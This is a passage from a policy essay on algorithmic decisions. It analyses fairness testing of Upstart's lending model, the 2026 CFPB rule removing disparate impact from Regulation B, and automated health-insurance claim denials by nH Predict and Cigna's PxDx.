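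Woods, in *Robophobia*, thinks this kind of distrust is a harmful bias. He argues that we should ask whether a machine does better than whatever it would replace, not whether it has flaws. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human even when they knew the human was less effective. The history of credit partly supports him. Before the 1970s, credit managers relied on "intuition" about women, and lenders typically made women find a man to co-sign.

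Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. He compares Tesla's own figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with one per 492,000 miles for American drivers in general, without adjusting for the kinds of road or the crashes each figure includes. He also concedes that badly designed algorithms can worsen inequality, and that some patients may reasonably value a doctor who treats them with dignity.

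Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), who broadly favour algorithms, point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that avoiding an algorithm looks like a mistake when it is known to outperform people, but may or may not be one when nobody knows which is better. Loan applicants rarely know which is better, because lenders don't tell them how often their models wrongly refuse people.

An applicant may also have good reason to prefer a less accurate decision-maker whose mistakes can be corrected. Suppose a loan officer wrongly refuses 4% of good applicants but reverses half of those refusals when people complain. A model wrongly refuses only 3%, but nobody can change its decisions. After complaints, the officer has turned away 2% of good applicants and the model 3%.

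Woods could answer that the bank should keep the model and add the complaints desk. If the desk again reversed half of the wrongful refusals, only 1.5% of good applicants would go without a loan, which is better than either arrangement. I would not expect every desk to manage that, because applicants must know that they can complain, and the reviewer must examine the file instead of reading the score back to them.

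## Upstart's loan model and the search for a fairer one

A complaints desk helps the applicants who use it, but it cannot show whether a lender refuses one racial group more often than necessary. That requires comparing whole groups, which economists have done for both loan officers and algorithms.

### Loan officers and automated lenders

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) provide some of the best evidence on mortgage pricing in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. They studied American mortgages that two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee against default. The price of the guarantee depends on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once a lender has paid that price, a default costs the lender little, so the lender has no risk-based reason to charge different rates to two borrowers who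 match on both measures. Yet Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers who matched them on both. Across these mortgages and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, the difference came to more than $450 million a year.

The published version of the paper found that online lenders had about the same gap as other lenders on the guaranteed mortgages, and a smaller one only on some of the government-insured loans. An early draft had estimated that online lenders discriminated 40% less than lenders who met their customers in person.

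Automation did more good in the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to small American businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, but private lenders chose which firms to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms relied heavily on automated online lenders. In the working paper, these firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely to borrow from one than similar firms in the same zip code and industry. When traditional banks automated their procedures, they lent more to Black-owned firms, which is good evidence that removing people from the process helped. But these lenders did not have to predict who would repay, which is the hard part of ordinary lending and where a model can go wrong.

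In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) trained traditional and machine-learning models to predict default on the same American mortgages. The machine-learning models were more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. In a simulated credit market, switching to the machine-learning models widened the gap in interest rates between racial groups. This happened mainly because the new models could fit more complicated patterns, and less because they could work out a borrower's race from other data.

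Replacing loan officers with software may remove the officers' prejudices, but the size of the remaining gap depends on which model the lender chooses. One lender let outsiders investigate that choice in unusual detail.

### The complaint about college data

Upstart, an online platform launched in 2014, uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets personal loans from its partner banks and at what interest rate. The model considers the applicant's education as well as her credit record. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but it began grouping colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' entrance-test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one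 minority had the same average as the rest.

In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model. Under the agreement, the firm would look for alternatives "that maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The parties disagreed for much of the next three years about how to judge whether an alternative did so.

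Relman Colfax tested only the version of the model that already had the new college data, so nobody measured the effect of that change. As a result, nobody directly answered the complaint that led to the monitoring.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of the firm's four reports, sets out the legal test for disparate impact as it then stood. A court would ask whether a lending practice put a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it served a legitimate business need, and whether the lender could meet that need in a way that harmed the group less. For a lender that uses a model, this less discriminatory alternative is usually another model.

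### From a surname to an approval ratio

Except for mortgages, American lenders usually don't know their applicants' race. Auditors have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose that half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in her neighbourhood. The probability that she is Black is then

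(0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3

Relman Colfax would count her as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one, which mixes the two groups' results. If every applicant had an even chance of being Black or white, the auditor would calculate the same approval rate for both groups, however differently the lender treated them. Real surnames and addresses predict race better than that, but the measured gap in approval rates may still be smaller than the true one.

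The auditor then divides the approval rate of the group she is worried about by the rate of the comparison group. If a lender approves 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, this *adverse impact ratio* is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Relman Colfax's second report (2021) treats a gap as serious if the ratio of approval rates is below 0.90 and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 40% of white applicants were approved, for example, the Black approval rate would have to be below 36%. Employment regulators traditionally use a looser threshold of 0.80. Relman Colfax justifies the stricter one partly by arguing that a lender can easily rebuild an automated model and measure the effect, while an employer can seldom be sure what a different way of hiring would do. By this reasoning, automated decisions should meet a higher standard than human ones because they are easier to repair.

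Relman Colfax did not adjust the ratio for credit scores or income. The New York regulator that investigated the Apple Card made such adjustments because it wanted to know whether women and men with similar finances got similar credit limits. Relman Colfax wanted to know whether the lender could replace its model, including the ordinary financial measures in it, with one that did the same job and refused fewer Black applicants. A regression that holds credit scores constant cannot be used to test this, because using it means assuming that the lender needs those scores.

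Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The public reports omit the exact figures as commercially sensitive. Women's ratio was also below 1, but above 0.90. No group faced an interest-rate gap large enough to count as serious under the firm's standards.

According to the reports, none of this proves illegal discrimination, and such gaps are common in credit models. Relman Colfax did not find that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, but it could not rule out that several inputs did so in combination. In *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, National Mortgage News quoted Upstart as calling the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

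### Model 2 and Model 4

To look for alternatives, Relman Colfax and its statisticians retrained the model with different combinations of inputs left out and different training settings. Even 30 inputs can be combined in more than a billion ways, so they used a search program to pick promising combinations. They measured each new model's accuracy and approval ratios. They used estimated race to compare the finished models, but no model received it as an input.

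A new model also had to avoid causing serious gaps for other groups, which Relman Colfax judged by the 0.90 threshold. Suppose a change raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Relman Colfax would allow it because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90, although a rule against harming any group at all would forbid it.

Most of the models failed on accuracy or fairness. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two that did better. It measures accuracy with an error score that Upstart uses (lower is better). It estimates the effect on business by assuming that the current model's predictions are correct.

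| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would directly raise its income. The banks and investors who fund the loans would bear the losses, and Upstart had reason to worry that they would take their money elsewhere.

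Those estimated losses may be too high. If the estimates assume that the current model is correct, they will tend to count another model's disagreements with it as errors. The selective labels problem adds to this, since the measured accuracy of either model doesn't improve when it correctly identifies a good borrower whom Upstart refused. Relman Colfax found signs that all three models overestimated how many people would default.

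Model 2 was essentially as good as the current model at predicting default. Upstart's error score also covers early repayment, which costs investors interest, so some of the lost accuracy may have been in predicting who would repay early. Investors care about early repayment, but few people would consider it a strong reason to keep a racial gap. Model 4 involved a more serious tradeoff, because it would refuse fewer people who would have repaid but lend to more people who would not, some of whom would be worse off for having borrowed.

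Relman Colfax said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but by the time it finished its tests, Upstart had replaced the model on which the tests were based. The firm had compared the two alternatives using applicants from early 2021, and the report came out in September 2022. It could only recommend that Upstart use the same method on its later models.

### How much accuracy counts as a loss

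Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to accept a fairer model if its error fell within the range expected from the current model. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly. An example with invented numbers shows how much these standards differ. Suppose testers try both models on the same five groups of past borrowers.

| Group of borrowers | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
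|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
| 2 | 990 | 994 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |

The current model's error varies a lot from group to group. Its standard deviation is 22.4, so the standard error of its average is

22.4 / √5 ≈ 10

Relman Colfax found this figure for Upstart's real model. The firm would compare the alternative's extra 4.8 points with that 10 and conclude that the alternative performs within the current model's normal range. Model 4's extra 15.3 points would put it outside that range.

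Upstart would look at the last column, where the alternative does worse on every group by nearly the same amount. The average difference is 4.8, with a standard error of about 0.4, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

I think Upstart has the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another. Some groups of borrowers are harder to predict than others, and comparing the models on the same group removes that variation. But even a certain loss of accuracy can be too small to matter, and Upstart's test does not measure whether it is.

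Relman Colfax's standard does not quite measure that either, because its tolerance shrinks as testers use more data, while the cost of a lost point of accuracy depends on the loans. With 15 groups instead of five, the firm calculated a range of about 5 points instead of 10, which Model 2 would only just have met. A lender with a very large test set would have to give up almost no accuracy, while a lender with little data might have to give up a good deal.

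The firm also offered evidence that small differences on test data may disappear in use. It trained a simplified version of the current model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five groups. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because the researchers tested only one later quarter and had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to drop from the alternative, which gave it some benefit of hindsight.

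According to Relman Colfax, some other lenders accept a fairer model if a standard measure of accuracy falls by no more than 5%, often because they would tolerate the same fall for other reasons. Upstart replied that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible. Its practice gives this some support, since it normally updates its model only for an improvement of at least one point and so would consider a gain of 4.8 points worth having.

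### What Upstart accepted and refused

Relman Colfax's final report (2024) says Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's recommendations. Upstart improved the tests for unequal results that it runs before every update and began checking whether individual inputs stood in for race, sex or age. It also started using the 0.90 threshold and searched for alternative models when a ratio fell below it. Upstart rejected the standard for accuracy, and the parties ended the monitoring in March 2024 without agreeing on another.

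That refusal weakens much of the rest. Training makes the current model as accurate as possible on the lender's chosen measure, so a fairer model will usually score at least slightly worse. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy can search for a fairer model before every update and hardly ever adopt one. Relman Colfax warns that the testing could then become "window-dressing".

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) is more optimistic about how often a search will succeed. It argues that many different models can usually perform a task about equally well, and that in nearly all cases one of them will be less discriminatory. This is easy to reconcile with Upstart's experience if "equally well" allows for a small loss in performance, which Upstart would not accept.

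Upstart offered two other remedies. It said it had developed a more efficient way to search for fairer models, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and training then reduces them. It reported substantial improvements, which Relman Colfax did not verify. Upstart planned to use this method mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, because of the cost, and to use older methods between 0.80 and 0.90. The other remedy was a special purpose credit program, which lets lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. The Legal Defense Fund, the Student Borrower Protection Center and Relman Colfax decided not to take part, without judging the program's merits.

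The health-care algorithm in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues was easier to repair because it predicted the wrong variable, cost instead of illness. Upstart's model predicts repayment, which is what its investors want to know. If it underestimated how many Black applicants would repay, that would be an error in the ordinary sense, and Upstart tests for it separately. But a model can predict equally well for both groups and still approve fewer Black applicants, because on average they have lower incomes or shorter credit records. Further testing won't settle whether a lender ought to reduce that gap, or what it should give up to do so, because those are questions about fairness.

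A fairer model may also be worth the lost profit. Suppose that 10,000 Black applicants apply to a lender that approves 40% of white applicants. If a new model raises the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 0.85 to 0.90, it approves 3,600 of the Black applicants instead of 3,400. Somebody then has to decide whether 200 more loans justify a few per cent less profit. Until 2026, federal law at least required lenders to consider that question seriously.

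### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover this kind of unintended discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

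The Bureau's main reason was that the regulation did not match the Act. It concluded that aligning the two was "paramount" and outweighed the interests of people who had relied on the old reading. It also noted that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement.

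The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents borrowers' interests, argues against the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It says that for 50 years regulators and courts had read the Act as covering disparate impact, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. NCLC says the Court approved of the same words in a 1971 employment case, which the Act's drafters had in mind.

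The history seems to support the critics, but the Bureau's argument is strongest if a court looks only at the text. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so borrowers can still bring such claims under the Act if they persuade a judge that the Bureau is wrong. Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

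That question is before the courts in two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the Act and that the Bureau ignored important comments. The Alliance, whose lawyers include the firm Relman Colfax, did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it decides. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in Boston's federal district on 29 October. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them.

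The rule also blocks much of the compromise Upstart had suggested. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program, and NCLC expects the new paperwork to end most such programs.

### The laws that remain

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgage lending, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overrule the Court. The Act covers loans used to buy or improve a home, or secured by one. It does not cover most personal loans, car loans or credit cards, so it would not apply to most of what Upstart's model did in these tests.

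Borrowers who want those other loans depend on their state for protection. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal results can be illegal there. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

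State laws face challenges too. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to make choices based on race, which federal law forbids.

This objection also applies to the search for fairer models. Relman Colfax's method keeps race out of each decision about an applicant, but it uses estimated race to choose between models. The Bureau's new commentary forbids neutral-looking criteria that act as proxies and that a lender "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people of a particular race. A lender that drops an input because doing so would raise approvals of Black applicants could reasonably answer that the remaining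 inputs are ordinary financial data, not proxies. But a cautious lawyer might still advise the lender not to search, and the law would then discourage a search it once encouraged.

### Who still has a reason to look

The federal ban on intentional discrimination remains, but it is better suited to policing loan officers than models. It applies to an officer who charges Black customers more because they are Black, but a model that never receives an applicant's race can produce a larger gap without anyone intending it. For most personal loans, the Bureau's rule means federal regulators will no longer ask a lender to measure such a gap or consider a model that would shrink it.

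None of this makes the gap harder to find. Upstart's engineers can still compute the ratio in an afternoon, and the published reports explain the method well enough for others to copy it. But the argument from repair also depends on somebody looking for the gap, and Mullainathan had wanted a regulator to make sure somebody did.

Lenders have commercial reasons to repair some faults. If a model overestimates the risk of lending to Black applicants, the lender is turning away profitable customers. But the lender may not notice, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. If a fairer model would reduce investors' profits, the lender has a reason not to look for one, especially because a record of the search could help a borrower who sues under state law.

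Outsiders could search for fairer models instead. The legal scholar Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, doubts that companies can be trusted to carry out a costly search for alternatives to their own models, and would leave the job to plaintiffs, provided that they can get the data. He would require a lender to drop proxies for race when this doesn't reduce accuracy, and suggests that lawmakers could cap the use of proxies where this would reduce accuracy only slightly. But the data may be hard to get. Upstart cooperated voluntarily, and the work still took more than three years, partly because of the precautions needed to protect its secrets. It will be harder to get that cooperation from a lender that no longer fears a federal claim.

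A state may have more influence than its share of borrowers suggests. A lender that runs one model for the whole country cannot easily make it fairer only for people in New Jersey, so a repair that one state requires could reach applicants in every state. Mullainathan claims this advantage for algorithms. But the lender could instead train a separate model for the strict states and keep the old one everywhere else.

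## Health insurers' automated claim denials

American health insurers also use algorithms to limit what they pay for, but they generally say that a doctor makes every refusal. If doctors really do make these decisions, patients get the speed of a machine and still have a person who might listen to them. Two systems, nH Predict and PxDx, are good tests of whether this happens. Both had run for years before journalists brought them to wide attention in 2023, since a wrongly refused claim is as easy to overlook as a wrongly refused loan.

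### How nH Predict forecasts a nursing stay

After a bad fall, older Americans often go from hospital to a nursing home for a few weeks of rehabilitation. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, covers the stay if they need daily skilled care that "as a practical matter" only a nursing home can provide. Many people get their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, under Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, has used a company called naviHealth to manage such stays since July 2019, and bought it in 2020.

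naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar patients in a database of 6 million, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024). It then estimates how well she can move and think, what care she will need, how long she will stay and when she will leave.

UnitedHealth Group describes the next steps in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help decide when to review whether she still needs the nursing home. Coordinators may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who cannot approve them passes the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors,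 and only these doctors can end the coverage. The company says they do this "without relying on nH Predict".

At least one naviHealth doctor did cite the forecast. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin, had a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page on the reporters who covered her case. Records obtained by the health news outlet STAT show that shortly before, a medical director had cited the 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer qualified. Her case does not directly refute UnitedHealth's statement, because her insurer was a different company that had hired naviHealth and the statement describes current practice. But her case makes it harder to believe that doctors ignore the forecast.

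An accurate forecast can still make a bad deadline. Suppose that five similar patients need 10, 13, 16, 20 and 24 days. Their average is

(10 + 13 + 16 + 20 + 24) / 5 = 16.6

If the insurer stops paying for all five patients on day 17, two of them lose coverage before they have recovered. An auditor who compared the forecast with the average stay would find nothing wrong, much as the actuaries found nothing wrong with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost.

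The target variable may also be a problem, because a database of past stays records when patients left, which may not be when they were ready to leave. If some left because an insurer had stopped paying, the model will learn from those early departures and forecast shorter stays for later patients.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients are suing the company, alleging that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors.

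The widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which says that UnitedHealth knew its model had this error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The amended complaint explains that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs also say that patients who win an appeal soon receive another denial, which would mean that an appeal does not repair the error even for the patient who wins it.

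No court has found any of this to be true. Judge John Tunheim let part of the case go ahead in February 2025, but at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. He dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two remaining claims rest on UnitedHealthcare's contract with its members, which says the company's clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the reversal figures and adds that one of them seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

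Better evidence comes from naviHealth's own documents. Potter reports that the documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024. According to Axios (2024), they obtained documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and found that UnitedHealthcare refused a larger share of requests each year as it automated its process. The District Court's *Order* (2026) in the Lokken case summarises the report as finding that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

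The increase is a good reason to suspect the new process, but it does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong. It was also in denials of prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before care begins whether to pay, whereas Lokken lost his coverage partway through a stay. UnitedHealth says its doctors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation. Other software or a stricter policy could have caused the rise.

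| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict decide who lost coverage? | It replaced the doctors | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has left the question for later |
| How often were denials wrong? | More than 90% fail on appeal | UnitedHealth denies it, and no court has tested the figure |
| Did staff have to follow the forecast? | They could lose their jobs if they did not | UnitedHealth denies it, but internal documents set the 1% target |
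| Did denials increase? | They rose without justification | Senate staff found a large rise but did not show that nH Predict caused it |

The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company rewarded its coordinators. But the company can withhold the data, rules and source code, because the judge did not think they mattered to a contract claim. An auditor would need them to re-run the system. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that doctors did not really decide coverage, without anyone learning how often the forecasts were wrong.

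A trial is at least a year away. Under the timetable Elkins (2026) set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs must ask by 31 December to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September the District Court (2026) moved one deadline and asked both sides to propose extensions to others. Even if the plaintiffs win, patients may not be compensated for the care they missed. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken (2026) says one of the plaintiffs' main theories is that members overpaid for their plans. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

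### Cigna's batches of denials

PxDx, from the medical shorthand for procedure and diagnosis, is much simpler. When Cigna receives a bill for certain tests and treatments, the software compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna does not consider the procedure acceptable for that diagnosis, the software flags the claim, and a company doctor signs the denial along with many others, according to Consumer Action (2023).

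Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes these figures from an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which suggests that some batches went even faster.

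At the average speed, the doctors' total working time for those two months was

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

If they had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Checking claims against a list of codes is sensible here, because a wrong code is often a clerical mistake and the patient has already had the test, so the dispute is usually over a few hundred dollars. But the doctor's signature adds nothing if PxDx only checks codes, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a medical judgment if the denial is meant to be one.

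PxDx should be one of the easiest systems to repair, because correcting one bad entry in the list would change every later decision based on it. But someone has to notice the bad entry first, and doctors who never open a patient's file will not. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, arguing that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. The court ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss on 31 March 2025, and Cigna filed its answer to the complaint in May, according to Georgetown Law's case list, which suggests that at least part of the lawsuit survived. In September 2026, Potter described Cigna as still fighting it.

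### Reversal rates and error rates

An appeal gives redress to the patient who makes it, but for nursing care it may come too late, because a patient who loses coverage has to pay for her own care or leave the facility while she appeals. Partly for this reason, Judge Tunheim did not require the Lokken plaintiffs to finish all four levels of Medicare appeals before suing.

Appeals are also a poor guide to how many unappealed denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials and, matching the lawsuit's figures, 20 people (0.2%) appeal and 18 of them (90%) win. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, insurers with very different numbers of wrong denials could produce these results.

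| Wrong denials | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Appeals by people rightly refused | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 18 of 1,000 | 2 of 9,000 | 90% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 18 of 5,000 | 2 of 5,000 | 90% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 18 of 9,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 90% |

Only the insurer in the last row has a 90% error rate among its denials. That row would match the real situation only if people with a good case were no more likely to appeal than people with a hopeless one, which seems unlikely. The error rate could also be above 90%, if the patients with the best cases are too ill to appeal or have no relatives to help. The 18 successful appeals show that 18 denials were wrong, but nobody has checked the 9,980 that went unchallenged, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

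Real figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market narrow this range only a little. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. The share of all denials reversed was therefore about

0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 10%

No one challenged the other 88%, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. Even the lower figure assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake, but sometimes an insurer reverses a denial because the doctor sends records it had not seen, or because it decides that paying is cheaper than arguing.

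The error rate among denials also differs from the error rate of the whole system. These insurers denied about 6% of requests, so even if every denial had been wrong, wrongful denials would have made up only about 6% of all decisions.

A better method is to draw denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have independent reviewers decide them again. The federal health department's inspector general did this with a sample of denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The result shows how far a reversal rate of 80% can be from the share of denials that reviewers find to be wrong. It does not measure nH Predict's error rate, because UnitedHealthcare only began using nH Predict in July 2019. More recently, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley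 cited newer inspector general reports when they demanded records from the three insurers that Senate staff had investigated, according to Blumenthal's office.

### Whether the reviewer can show compassion

A Cigna doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds does not know about a patient's hardship, so his authority to make an exception does not help her.

As described, naviHealth's process seems kinder to patients. Coordinators work with patients and their families, and any coordinator can approve more days of care, while a refusal requires a doctor. Hilton (2025) reports in *Minnesota judge* that after a judge let the lawsuit continue, UnitedHealth praised its "compassionate clinicians" and said that its medical directors, not AI, make the decisions.

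The 1% target leaves little room for that kindness. On a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target may have applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, but that would give her only slightly more freedom. If she had 20 patients with that forecast, their expected total would be 332 days, and she could exceed it by only 3.3. Unless other patients left early, a coordinator who gave one frightened widow an extra week would miss the target and hurt her own performance review.

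An algorithm's recommendation can also influence people who have no target to meet. Doctors in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did little to correct a biased score, even though they could overrule it. Human review can also introduce mistakes, as when a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus.

Many of these patients need somebody to apply the rule properly, not make an exception for them. Frances Walter lived alone and had a shattered shoulder, and the legal test for coverage included whether she could manage at home "as a practical matter". A reviewer who took the time to ask her about this would have been kinder and more accurate.

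It is much harder to say whether doctors working without an algorithm would refuse fewer people. The 2023 figures do not separate denials that began with an algorithm from those that a person made unaided. The closest comparison is UnitedHealthcare's denial rate before and after 2019, but too much else may have changed to isolate the algorithm's effect. An insurer could test this properly by hiding the forecast from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and having independent doctors check a sample of both groups' decisions.

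The number of requests matters too. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, required fewer than 400,000 prior authorisations in 2023, or about one per hundred people, compared with nearly two per person in Medicare Advantage. Doctors of most patients in traditional Medicare did not have to request approval, so neither a human nor a machine could wrongly refuse it before treatment.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

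California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also let state regulators inspect their software and must periodically review its accuracy. Arizona and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

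SB 1120's provisions on inspection and accuracy may matter more than its provision on doctors. Many states already required medical directors to review patients' files when ProPublica exposed PxDx, which Cigna had used for more than a decade. The courts must decide whether Cigna broke such rules, but the rules did not stop it from using PxDx. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, and a regulator who looked only for a doctor's signature would find one on all 300,000 denials.

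SB 1120 probably cannot govern UnitedHealthcare's use of nH Predict either. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which is why Judge Tunheim dismissed much of the Lokken case. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required these plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances when they use algorithms, as KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains. naviHealth responded that its forecasts "are estimates only" and that it does not use them to decide coverage. A company that takes this position can say it already complies, and outsiders cannot easily check.

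The Senate staff recommended measures that depend less on the insurer's own description. According to AJMC, they wanted Medicare to audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply and to write rules limiting how much predictive software influences human reviewers. Regulators could also require insurers to report how many denials each doctor signs and how long each review takes, which would make it easy to spot a doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month.

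### Medicare's own trial

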